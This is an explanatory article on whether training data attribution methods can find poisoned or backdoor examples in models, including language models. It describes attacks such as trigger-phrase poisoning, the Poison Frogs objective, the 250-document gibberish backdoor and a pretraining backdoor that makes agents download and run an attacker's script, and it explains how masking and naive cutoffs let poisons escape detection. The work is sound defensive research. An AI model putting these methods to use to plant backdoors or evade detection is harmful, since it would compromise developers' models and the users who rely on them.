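# Can training data attribution reliably find poisoned or backdoor-inserting examples?

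## What are poisoned training examples, and how does attribution look for them?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model does something its developer didn't intend. These examples are called poisoned examples, or poisons. Large models are exposed to this attack because their developers gather training data from places where outsiders can write, such as public web pages, open datasets, and conversations with users.

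Training data attribution methods score training examples by their contribution to a given model output. Researchers built them to explain and debug models, but they could also serve as a defence. If a few poisoned examples caused a bad behaviour, they should rank near the top, and the developer could delete them and retrain the model. How well this can work depends on the kind of attack, what the defender has to start from, and how one measures success.

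### Backdoors and single-input attacks

Much of the research on poisoning concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a visual pattern or a phrase. The classic image example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which added a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, to photographs of stop signs, labelled them as speed-limit signs, and trained a traffic sign detector on a mixture of these and clean images. The detector then classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the poisoned examples, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. The detector also labelled a real stop sign with a Post-it stuck on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

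The 90.3% is the attack success rate, the share of targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists it separately from clean performance, the model's quality on all other inputs. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs a high attack success rate and unchanged clean performance.

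Poisoning works much the same way in text. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used the phrase "James Bond" as a trigger and planted between 20 and 400 poisons in a set of roughly 5,000 examples that teach a language model to follow instructions. Many of these poisons were hostile sentences about James Bond labeled "positive". After training, models with 3 and 11 billion parameters classified nearly all negative texts that mentioned James Bond as positive, on thirteen tasks they had not been trained on. As few as 100 poisons had a consistent effect.

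Those poisons have wrong labels, which a careful human checker could catch, so Wan and colleagues also built a clean-label attack, in which the labels are correct. They searched for positive texts that mentioned the trigger often but that a language model rated as negative. An example would be a lukewarm review that says James Bond rescues a bland film.

Some attacks need no trigger at all. In what NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls targeted poisoning, the attacker wants a wrong answer on a small number of chosen inputs and leaves those inputs untouched. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how to do this with correct labels. Suppose the attacker wants the model to mistake one particular photograph of a fish, the target, for a dog. The attacker takes an ordinary dog picture *b* and searches for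 an image *x* that minimises

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²,

where *t* is the target and *f* gives the activations in the network's last layer before the output. The first term pulls the poison towards the fish as the network represents it. The second keeps it looking like the dog picture to a person, with β setting the balance. A human labels the result "dog", correctly, and training then bends the boundary between the classes until the poison falls on the dog side, taking the nearby fish with it.

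When only the last layer was retrained, on 1,800 images, the attack succeeded with a single poisoned image in all 1,099 attempts, each with a different target. The attack was harder when every layer was retrained, with success rates of up to 60% using about 50 poisoned images.

Searching the training data for a backdoor's trigger can miss the poisons. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) describes an attack that makes the trigger phrase "James Bond" count as positive, using between 1 and 50 poisons that share no words with the phrase. One is the garbled sentence "J flows brilliant is great". Such poisons are connected to the behaviour by their effect on the model, which attribution tries to measure.

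### How few poisons are enough

Earlier work tended to describe an attacker as controlling some percentage of the training data. Even 0.1% of a large language model's training data is an enormous amount of text, so the threat seemed remote. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the absolute number of poisoned examples matters, rather than the percentage.

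They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or piece of a word). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, and repeated every configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real document, followed by a trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. According to Anthropic's account of the work, the trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. The poison was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

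The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable. When the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output by 50, the text was already visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

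The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that shapes a model's behavior. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate with the number of poisoned examples held fixed.

The figure of 250 documents, though, is for one simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and was measured before any further training on clean data. Harder behaviours take more poisoned documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) planted documents stating that file paths containing the word "anthropic" call for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address, then put the models through several rounds of clean further training, as a developer would. With 250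 poisoned documents, the attack success rate was 0% for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, in single runs. With some 500,000, or 0.1% of the corpus, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts.

The attacker must also get the documents into the corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training set. To get 250 poisoned comments into the training set, an attacker would have to post on between 100,000 and 1 million pages, which is feasible with automated commenting.

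### Scoring examples by their contribution

The plainest definition of an example's contribution is its leave-one-out effect: the change in an output when the developer removes that example and retrains the model. The output whose causes the defender seeks is the query. Write *q* for the query, θ for the parameters after training on everything, and θ₋z for the parameters after training on everything except example *z*. With *L* for the loss, which is low when the model gives the query's answer a high probability, the effect of *z* is

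*L*(*q*; θ₋z) − *L*(*q*; θ).

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that the answer in the query need not be the right one, which makes the idea usable against poisons. For the doctored stop sign, the defender pairs the photograph with the wrong label, "speed limit". An example gets a positive score if removing it makes that label less probable and so raises the loss on it.

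Computing exact scores is infeasible for any sizeable model, since a million examples would require a million training runs. Even then, the scores would depend partly on the random seed. Practical methods therefore approximate them. Hammoudeh and Lowd divide these methods into those that retrain the model and those that use gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise a loss fastest.

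Influence functions need only the finished model. They estimate how its parameters would shift if one training example had slightly less weight, and how that shift would change the query's loss. The estimate combines the example's gradient, the query's gradient, and the curvature of the loss over the whole training set.

TracIn instead tracks how training on an example affects the query's loss. Each training step on an example moves the parameters against that example's gradient, which also lowers the query's loss to the extent that the two gradients point the same way. TracIn takes the dot product of the two gradients at several saved checkpoints, weights each product by the learning rate at that checkpoint, and adds up the results.

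Both have a storage problem, because a gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. TRAK uses random projection to compress each gradient to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. It then computes its scores from the compressed gradients and averages them over several trained models.

Retraining on subsets stays closer to the original definition. The defender trains many models, each on a random part of the data, and compares the outputs for the query from models trained with a given example and models trained without it. Each run provides information about every example, so this takes far fewer runs than leave-one-out, though still too many for a large language model.

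Representation similarity compares the model's internal activations on a training example with its activations on the query. A high score means only that the model processes the two similarly. It doesn't estimate what effect removing the example would have. The method takes little compute, though, and it may be enough to find poisoned examples that share a trigger with the query.

### What the defender has to start from

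All of these methods compare training examples with a query, and defenders differ in what they can use as one. A defender may have a bad output, such as gibberish reported by a user or a car's misreading of a sign. The defender then uses that output as the query and tries to trace it back to the training examples that caused it. NIST calls this task poison forensics.

Another defender may have verified a few poisoned examples, perhaps because a reviewer came across them, but not found them all. The defender can then use the known poisons in place of the query, ranking the remaining training examples by how similar their effects on the model, or their representations, are to those of the known poisons.

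The third possibility is that the defender knows nothing about an attack and wants to check a dataset before releasing a model. With no bad output to use as a query, attribution needs a substitute, such as each example's effect on the model's loss on that same example. Most developers are in this position, but many published detectors assume the defender knows more. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that existing methods often require labelled backdoor examples or knowledge of the attacker's goal. Their scanner, built at Microsoft, starts from the model files alone and tries to reconstruct the trigger. If it succeeds, the defender can use the trigger to produce a bad output, which can then serve as the query.

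A method's good score in one of these situations is weak evidence that it will do well in the others. Ranking poisons against a triggered output is much easier than picking them out with no output to explain.

### Counting success

When poisons are rare, accuracy can rank a useless detector above a useful one. Suppose 100 of a dataset's 100,000 examples, or 0.1%, are poisons. A detector that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate. A detector that flags 1,000 examples, including 90 of the poisons, is only 99.08% accurate, because it wrongly flags 910 clean examples and misses 10 poisons.

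Recall and precision describe it better. Recall is the share of all poisons that are flagged, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisons, here 90 out of 1,000, or 9%. Both depend on how many examples the defender flags. To judge the whole ranking, researchers plot precision against recall at every cut-off and measure the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The AUPRC is 1 when every poison ranks above every clean example. For a random ranking, it is about the share of poisons in the data, here 0.001.

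Suppose two of ten ranked examples are poisons, in first and fourth place. The precision is 1 at the first poison and 2/4 at the second. A common way to compute the AUPRC is to average these, which gives 0.75.

AUPRC is a harsh measure when poisons are rare. If 900 clean examples rank above all 100 poisons in the larger dataset, the AUPRC is only about 0.05, even though every poison outranks 99% of the clean data. That ranking is tedious for a team that has to read each flagged example, but a team that simply deletes the top 1,000 removes every poison and loses 0.9% of its clean data, which may be acceptable for web text. AUPRC therefore needs to be read alongside recall at a stated number of flagged examples.

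The recall a defender needs depends on how many poisons the attacker planted. In the gibberish experiments, 250 poisons worked and 100 did not. If the poisons that remain after filtering have the same effect as if they had been the only ones planted, a defender facing 250 needs to remove 150, a recall of 60%. A defender facing 5,000 needs to remove 4,900, a recall of 98%. Poisons are easy to write, and Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall.

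To find poisons reliably, a method must reach high recall without discarding too much clean data, and it must do so on attacks it wasn't tuned for. These must include attacks by an adaptive attacker, who knows the detection method and designs the poisons to evade it. This requirement comes from experience with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters after training to make a model err. NIST describes how one group of researchers got past 13 published defences against adversarial examples by tailoring their attacks to the defences.

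## How much can a few bad examples change a trained model?

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay usable when part of the data is bad. Two of its main measures are the influence function, which describes the effect of a tiny amount of bad data, and the breakdown point, which is the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate worthless. Statisticians developed both for simple estimates such as averages. They matter for poisoning because training a model is also estimation, and because the attribution method called influence functions takes its name and mathematics from this field.

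### Influence and breakdown in simple estimates

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated influence as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Let *T* be a rule that turns a distribution of data *F* into a number, such as its mean. Replace a small share *t* of the data with copies of a single value *x*, and call the result *F*ₜ. The influence of *x* is the change in the estimate per unit of bad data, as the share shrinks to zero:

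IF(*x*) = lim (*t*→0) [*T*(*F*ₜ) − *T*(*F*)] / *t*.

The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence function over all possible *x*. If it is finite, a small share ε of bad data can shift the estimate by at most about ε times that value.

If the clean data have mean μ, the contaminated data have mean (1 − *t*)μ + *tx*, so the influence of *x* on the mean is *x* − μ. This influence grows without limit as *x* moves away from μ, so the mean's gross-error sensitivity is infinite.

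A bad value's distance from the median *m*, by contrast, doesn't affect its influence on the median. Suppose the value lies above *m*. The clean data now make up only 1 − *t* of the total, so about ½ + *t*/2 of them must lie below the new median, instead of ½. To pass that extra *t*/2, the median moves up by about *t*/2 divided by *f*(*m*), the density of the clean data at *m*. The influence is therefore 1/(2*f*(*m*)) for any value above the median and −1/(2*f*(*m*)) for any value below it. For a standard normal distribution, the gross-error sensitivity is about 1.25.

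A derivative describes only the effect of slight contamination. The breakdown point describes resistance to heavier contamination, and is the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate without limit. Davies and Gather (2005) trace the idea to Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and a simpler version for finite samples to Donoho (1982) and Donoho and Huber (1983). In that version, an adversary replaces *m* of the *n* data points with arbitrary values, and the breakdown point is the smallest *m*/*n* that can move the estimate without limit.

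The numbers 1 to 9 have a mean and median of 5. Changing the 9 to 900 raises the mean to 104 but leaves the median at 5. An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad values that can move it arbitrarily far. One bad value is enough to do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/*n*, which goes to 0 as the dataset grows. The median stays within the range of the clean values until five of the nine are bad, and its breakdown point approaches 50% in large datasets. No sensible estimate of a dataset's centre can do better, because beyond that point most of the data are bad.

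*Short course on robust statistics* (2025) repeats a rule of thumb from a textbook by Hampel and colleagues that, for simple estimates of this kind, extrapolating from the influence function is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable up to half. The median of normal data fits this rule fairly well. With 10% of the data bad, the worst possible shift is 0.14 standard deviations, and the influence function predicts 0.125. With 40% bad, the worst shift is 0.97 and the prediction is 0.50.

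### The formula used in machine learning

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the same idea to trained models. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise *R*(θ), the average loss over *n* examples. At the minimum the gradient of *R* is zero. Now give one example *z* a little extra weight ε. The new minimum θ_ε satisfies

∇*R*(θ_ε) + ε∇*L*(*z*; θ_ε) = 0.

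For a small shift, the gradient of *R* changes in proportion to the distance moved, so ∇*R*(θ_ε) ≈ *H*(θ_ε − θ). Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *R*, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Solving for the shift gives

θ_ε − θ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*; θ).

Removing the example means setting ε to −1/*n*. The last step is to project the shift onto the gradient of the query's loss, which turns a change in parameters into a change in the output of interest:

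*L*(*q*; θ₋z) − *L*(*q*; θ) ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(*q*; θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*; θ).

The left side is the leave-one-out effect, and the right side needs no retraining.

The mean and the median are special cases. The mean minimises the average of the squared loss ½(*x* − θ)². Its gradient is θ − *x* and its curvature is 1, so −*H*⁻¹∇*L* is *x* − θ, as before. The median minimises the average of |*x* − θ|. The gradient of |*x* − θ| is +1 or −1 and the curvature of its average is 2*f*(*m*), so −*H*⁻¹∇*L* is again ±1/(2*f*(*m*)). Whether a single example can have unlimited influence therefore depends on the developer's choice of loss.

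Of the three factors, the example's gradient gives the direction and strength of its push on the parameters. In logistic regression, a simple classifier, the push is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Examples that the model fits well therefore have little influence compared with those it fits badly.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. If moving the parameters in some direction would raise the loss on many other examples, the curvature there is high and the parameters barely shift. If hardly any other example depends on that direction, even a modest gradient moves the parameters far. This should make backdoors easier to detect, because a trigger that appears only in the poisons gives them a direction that the clean data leave almost unconstrained. But the poisons also add curvature in that direction,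 which reduces the effect of removing any one of them.

The attribution score uses the query's gradient to count only the part of the parameter shift that affects the query's loss. A training example can therefore move the parameters a long way and still score near zero if the shift leaves that loss unchanged.

Koh and Liang used a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s to test whether the formula needed its first two factors. Many training images of 7s harmed the model's ability to recognise a test image of a 7, but without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help. Without the factor for how badly the model fits an example, the formula overestimated the influence of many examples.

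For a network with a million parameters, *H* would have a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang don't compute it directly. They approximate the product of *H*⁻¹ and the query's gradient once, then take the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient. The derivation assumes that training has reached the exact minimum of a strictly convex loss. Both assumptions generally fail for neural networks.

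### Breakdown in neural networks

The mean is the simplest case of least-squares training, and networks trained with least squares share its fragility. Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, proved this for networks that predict a number. They count a network as broken down when its predictions on the training inputs, or its estimate of the noise in the data, can grow without limit. The breakdown point is 0 with ordinary least-squares or maximum-likelihood training and 50% with a modified loss.

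The modified loss has a setting β between 0 and 1, where β = 0 is ordinary training. For normally distributed noise, it multiplies each example's effect on the parameter update by exp(−β*r*²/2), where *r* is the prediction error in standard deviations of the noise. With β = 0.5, an example with an error of 1 keeps 78% of its effect. An example with an error of 5 keeps only 0.2%, so it has about one-eightieth the effect of the first example, even though its error is five times larger.

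Limiting each example's influence isn't enough by itself. Ghosh and Jana point out that training on the absolute error, the loss that the median minimizes, still has a breakdown point of 0 in regression when the inputs can be extreme as well as the outputs. *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks* (Werner, 2022) explains that a loss with a bounded gradient may be robust to bad outputs, but bad inputs have extra leverage, and robustness to them requires a loss whose gradient falls back to zero for extreme values.

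The 50% guarantee holds only if the clean data follow the assumed model and the bad outputs lie ever further from the clean ones. These conditions fit errors from a broken sensor better than deliberate poisoning. Shafahi and colleagues' poisoned dog picture, for example, had a correct label and was not extreme in any way.

The breakdown theorem for regression doesn't directly apply to most models in the poisoning literature, because they are classifiers or language models, which don't predict a quantity that could go to infinity. They usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Jana and Ghosh (2026) note in *rSDNet* that training this way is again maximum likelihood estimation, so it has the same kind of sensitivity to bad data.

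The trimmed loss, a classical remedy for outliers, ignores the largest errors in each round of fitting. Keeping only the *h* smallest of *n* errors raises the breakdown point of linear regression from 1/*n* to (*n* − *h* + 1)/*n*. But Okuno and Yagishita (2023), in *Outlier-robust neural network training*, found that robust losses alone often fail in neural networks, because a network can be flexible enough to fit the outliers and the clean data at once. An outlier that the network fits has a small error, so trimming doesn't remove it.

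The parameters can meanwhile stay finite, so a breakdown point defined on parameters can miss the damage. Okuno and Yagishita instead use a functional breakdown point, defined on the network's outputs. It is roughly the smallest share of replaced data that lets the output curve vary without limit across the input space. They add a penalty on that variation to the trimmed loss and prove that the functional breakdown point is then at least (*n* − *h* + 1)/*n*. If training keeps *h* = 900 of *n* = 1,000 examples, the variation stays bounded even when 100 examples are replaced with arbitrary ones.

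Neither definition quite fits a backdoor, because a backdoored network can have ordinary parameters and its outputs are normal on almost every input, as with Gu and colleagues' traffic sign detector. Such an attack can succeed completely without causing breakdown in the statistical sense, so a breakdown point of 50% does not guarantee safety against 250 poisoned documents.

Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, study a newer, more relevant measure, which is the share of the data an adversary must change to move a statistic by a fixed, finite amount. In the numbers 1 to 9, driving the median to infinity takes five replacements, but moving it from 5 to 7 takes only two, by changing the 1 and the 2 to very large values. For a backdoor, the statistic would be the model's output on inputs with the trigger, and the fixed amount would be the change that counts as a successful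 attack. The paper derives formulas for one-dimensional estimates and for statistical tests, but not for networks. Souly and colleagues measured something roughly similar in experiments, by counting the documents needed to raise perplexity by a set amount. Their figure of 250 is an upper limit for that behaviour, because a cleverer attacker might need fewer.

### Why poisons ought to score high

The hope of finding poisons by attribution rests on an argument with three premises:

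1. If a few poisons have a large joint effect, each of them must have a large effect.
2. A large effect shows up in the example's own score.
3. Clean examples score lower.

Robust statistics partly supports the first premise. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) states that an estimator with a bounded influence function has a bounded approximate bias when the data are close to clean. It follows that if a tiny share of the data shifts an output a lot, that share must have very large influence. In Souly and colleagues' largest model, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Poisons with that share would need an average influence of about 625,000 per unit of weight to raise some loss by 1.

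That reasoning is about an average, and it assumes that the poisons' effects are additive. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that they aren't, since the attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250. If the 250 were added one at a time, the successive changes would have to sum to the whole effect, so some additions must matter a good deal. But the early ones might do almost nothing, and so might the late ones, once the model has learned the behaviour.

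This weakens the second premise more than the first. Hampel's derivative describes the effect of adding bad data to a clean dataset, but a defender has only the poisoned model and can only estimate the effect of removing one poisoned example. If the remaining 249 are enough to poison the model, removing one changes very little. *Short course on robust statistics* describes this effect as masking, where several outliers hide one another and a test rejects none of them. The rule of thumb about a quarter of the breakdown point offers no reassurance either, because the breakdown point here is 0.

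The one exact result for the third premise is also only about averages. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero, so their influence scores do too. If 100 poisons among 100,000 examples have an average score of 1, the clean examples average about −0.001. The influences on the mean balance in the same way in the changed list of nine numbers, where the 900 has an influence of 796 and the other eight have influences between −103 and −96.

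But the theory allows a particular clean example to score high, because an influence score measures how much the model depends on an example, whether or not it is poisoned. The formula gives high scores to examples that the model fits badly and that push its parameters in directions that have little effect on the loss for most other examples. A mislabelled photograph does both, and so may a correct example of something rare, such as a road sign found in only one town.

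### Robust training weakens the signal

Preventing poisoning can also make it harder to detect. In the list with the 900, the bad value stands out because of its large influence on the mean. It hardly affects the median, but the median's influence function gives the 900 exactly the same score as the 6, the 7 and the 8. The median is protected because it limits the influence of every value, and this also removes the difference a detector would have used.

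Ghosh and Jana's modified loss goes further by giving very distant outliers less influence than ordinary examples, so these outliers would rank near the bottom by size of score. The same trade-off applies to defences that train separate models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote.

If the protection is complete, the lost signal doesn't matter much. Partial protection is more of a problem, because the backdoor survives but each poison's score has shrunk towards those of the clean examples. A classical workaround is to fit the model robustly and then look at each example's error instead of its influence. The median of 5 leaves the 900 with an error of 895, which is easy to spot. In a neural network, this works only if the network hasn't learned to fit the poisons, and Okuno and Yagishita's experiments show that a flexible network easily learns to do so.

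### The cutoff can break down too

Even if the scores separate poisons from clean examples, the defender still has to decide how high a score is suspicious. A common method is to measure each score's distance from the mean in standard deviations. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for example, rescales influence scores across the training set this way. A defender might then flag every example that scores more than three standard deviations above the mean.

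The mean and the standard deviation are themselves estimates with a breakdown point of 0, and the poisons' scores are part of the data that go into them. Let a share *e* of the scores be identical outliers at *a*, and let the clean scores have mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. The overall mean is *ea*, and the overall variance is (1 − *e*)(*s*² + *ea*²). The distance of each outlier from the mean, in standard deviations, is therefore

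√(1 − *e*) · *a* / √(*s*² + *ea*²).

As *a* grows, this rises towards √((1 − *e*)/*e*) but never exceeds it. With 10% outliers the limit is 3, so when outliers make up 10% or more of the examples, no poisoned example can pass a cutoff of 3, however extreme its score.

Suppose 20% of the scores in a dataset are 10 and the rest follow a standard normal distribution. The two groups would be easy to tell apart on a chart. But the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 4.1, so the outliers are only 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, and the defender flags nothing.

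Estimates with a high breakdown point fix this problem. The median replaces the mean, and the median absolute deviation (MAD) replaces the standard deviation. The MAD is the median distance of the scores from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it agree with the standard deviation on normally distributed data, and Ghosh and Jana use this rescaled MAD to get a first estimate of the noise in their networks. In the example, the median is 0.32 and the rescaled MAD is 1.38. The outliers lie 7 rescaled MADs from the median, so the cutoff of three catches them all while flagging almost no clean examples.

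| Method | Centre | Spread | Distance of the outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 2.00 | 4.10 | 1.95 |
| Median and rescaled MAD | 0.32 | 1.38 | 7.00 |

This failure requires a large share of poisons, so it is no threat in pretraining. If 0.1% of the examples are poisons with identical scores, those scores can lie up to 31.6 standard deviations from the overall mean. Fine-tuning sets are more exposed. Wan and colleagues planted up to 400 poisons in about 5,000 examples, or 8%, where the limit is 3.4. To exceed a cutoff of three, poisons with identical scores would then have to lie at least 6.7 clean standard deviations from the clean mean. If a defender narrowed the search to 2,500 examples with the suspicious label and all 400 poisons were among them, the share would be 16%, and none could exceed the cutoff.

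When clean scores have heavy tails, a cutoff based on the median absolute deviation (MAD) flags more clean examples than one based on the standard deviation. The few clean examples that score far above the rest inflate the standard deviation but hardly affect the MAD, so the MAD cutoff is lower. A defender who can accept losing some clean data can avoid choosing between the two by removing a fixed number of top-ranked examples.

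## Why can scoring examples one at a time miss a group of poisons?

A good cutoff helps only if the poisons have high scores. Several poisons can keep one another's scores low, an effect called masking. Masking is easiest to see in a model with a single parameter, because every number can be worked out by hand.

### Two poisons on a line

Suppose a developer fits a line through the origin, *y* = β*x*, by least squares. The clean data are ten points at *x* = 1, *y* = 0, which give a slope of 0. An attacker adds two poisons at *x* = 10, *y* = 10. The least-squares slope is Σ*xy*/Σ*x*², so it rises to 200/210, or 0.952.

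Removing one poison lowers the slope from 0.952 to 100/110, or 0.909, a change of 0.043. The two single effects add up to 0.087, but removing both poisons returns the slope to 0, a change of 0.952. Removing both therefore has 22 times the effect of removing either one.

The influence function gives an even lower figure. For this model, the formula from the previous section reduces to *xr*/Σ*x*², where *r* is the point's error, *y* − β*x*. The line passes 0.476 below each poison, so each scores 10 × 0.476/210, or 0.023. The prediction for removing both is 0.045.

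An exact identity explains the gap. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, show that removing any set of points *S* changes the slope by

β − β₋S = (sum of *xr* over the points in *S*) / (sum of *x*² over the points not in *S*).

The numerator is additive. Each poison contributes 4.76 to it, and the two together contribute 9.52. The denominator is the curvature that the remaining points supply, and it shrinks as points leave. All three answers for the pair have the same numerator and differ only in what they divide it by:

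| Calculation for both poisons | Denominator | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function, summed | 210 | 0.045 |
| Exact single removals, summed | 110 | 0.087 |
| Exact joint removal | 10 | 0.952 |

The influence function keeps every point in the denominator. Exact removal of a single poison leaves its twin in the data, and the twin keeps the fitted line almost where the two poisons together had put it. The clean points determine the line only when both poisons are removed together.

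Planting more copies lowers the scores further:

| Poisons planted | Slope | Influence score of each poison | Exact effect of removing one | Exact effect of removing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.083 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 2 | 0.952 | 0.023 | 0.043 | 0.952 |
| 5 | 0.980 | 0.0038 | 0.0048 | 0.980 |

With five poisons the attack is slightly stronger than with one, yet each poison's influence score is more than twenty times smaller.

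### Masking, joint influence and swamping

Joint influence is the counterpart of masking. Konrad and Kuschnig define a set as having joint influence when removing it changes the output by more than the sum of its members' individual effects, as when removing the set changes the output by 0.952 but the individual effects add up to 0.087.

Bad points can also make clean ones look suspicious, which is called swamping. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces*, describe masking as a problem of false negatives and swamping as one of false positives. Both happen with the line, which misses each poison by 0.476 but each clean point by 0.952, so a defender who looks for badly fitted points would flag the ten clean ones first. *Outliagnostics* (2019) gives a test for swamping, which is whether the suspicious point stops being an outlier once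 the point that swamps it is removed. Here, deleting both poisons reduces the clean points' errors to zero.

The same thing happens in larger regressions. In a simulated example from *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026), 20 outliers among 200 cases distort the fit so much that many clean cases fall beyond the outlier cutoff. In one of Zhao and colleagues' simulations, a leave-one-out test calibrated to flag 5% of clean points flagged nearly all of them when the bad points were extreme enough.

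Zhao and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring each point's influence against many random subsets of the other points instead of the full dataset. A masked point can stand out in a subset that happens to contain few other bad points, so a point's largest influence across the subsets is good at revealing masked points. Its smallest influence is better at clearing swamped ones, because a clean point should look harmless in at least one subset. On a gene-expression dataset, the largest values flagged eleven points and the smallest flagged seven, the same seven that their combined procedure flagged.

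Training models on random subsets of the data might weaken masking among poisons for the same reason. In Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments, a random half of the data would contain about 125 of the 250 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100, which is not far below 125, so adding or removing a few poisoned documents might determine whether it works. But the defender would have to pretrain many models to find out.

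### When the ranking fails as well

Poisons can score low and still rank above the clean points. In the example with two poisons, each poison scores 0.023, while each clean point scores −0.0045 because removing it would make the line slightly steeper. Poisons also rank first in the examples with one poison and with five. A defender who deletes a fixed number of top-ranked points would catch them all, even though the predicted effect of deleting them is wrong by a factor of about 20.

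The ranking fails when something clean scores higher than the masked poisons. Add a thirteenth point to the example with two poisons, clean but unusual, at *x* = 1, *y* = 6. The slope is now 206/211, or 0.976, and the removals work out as follows:

| Points removed | New slope | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The unusual point | 0.952 | 0.024 |
| One poison | 0.955 | 0.021 |
| The unusual point and one poison | 0.909 | 0.067 |
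| Both poisons | 0.545 | 0.431 |

The unusual point now ranks first, even when each point is scored exactly by removing it alone. Influence functions give it a larger lead, with a score of 0.024 against 0.011 for each poison. A defender who deletes the top two points removes this clean example and only one poison, and the slope is still 0.909. Deleting the top three would have removed both poisons.

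How much masking hurts a defender therefore depends on how many clean examples score above the poisons and how many examples the defender can delete. If only one unusual clean example scores above them, the defender has to delete just one extra example to reach the poisons. But a web corpus may contain many unusual documents, and masking lowers the poisons' scores into the same range.

### Searching for the most influential set

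If scores for single examples can mislead, the defender would rather look for the whole group at once. The most influential set of size *k* is the *k* training examples whose joint removal changes the chosen output the most. The thirteen-point example has only 78 pairs, and checking them all shows that the two poisons are the most influential pair.

Checking every set is impractical on real data because the number of sets grows too fast. Konrad and Kuschnig calculate that checking every set of 10 points among 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set. At the same speed, checking every set of 11 would take about four and a half years. A defender also wouldn't usually know the right set size, *k*.

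Most methods avoid the search by adding up single scores. If a group's effect were the sum of its members' effects, the best set of size *k* would be the *k* examples with the highest scores, and sorting would find it. Influence functions are always additive in this way, but Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) stress in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this additivity comes from the first-order approximation and that the real effects of retraining are not additive.

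A common benchmark for attribution methods, the linear datamodeling score, relies on the same additive assumption. It measures how well sums of attribution scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu et al., 2024) questions whether a high result means that a method is accurate or only that it fits this assumption. The benchmark also almost never tests what happens when all the poisons are removed, because a random half of the data contains about half of them.

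### Small sets in real data

Additive searches can still find small groups of influential examples. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, used summed influence scores to test whether dropping a little data would overturn published results in economics. In many cases, dropping less than 1% of the sample reversed both the sign and the statistical significance of an estimated effect, including in the Oregon Medicaid experiment, a large randomised trial of health insurance. In a microcredit study, dropping 15 of more than 16,500 households produced a significant result in the opposite direction.

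Nobody had poisoned these datasets. Broderick and colleagues note that such sensitivity need not come from gross outliers or a badly chosen model. A small set with a large joint effect therefore does not prove an attack, and a defender who finds one still has to inspect it.

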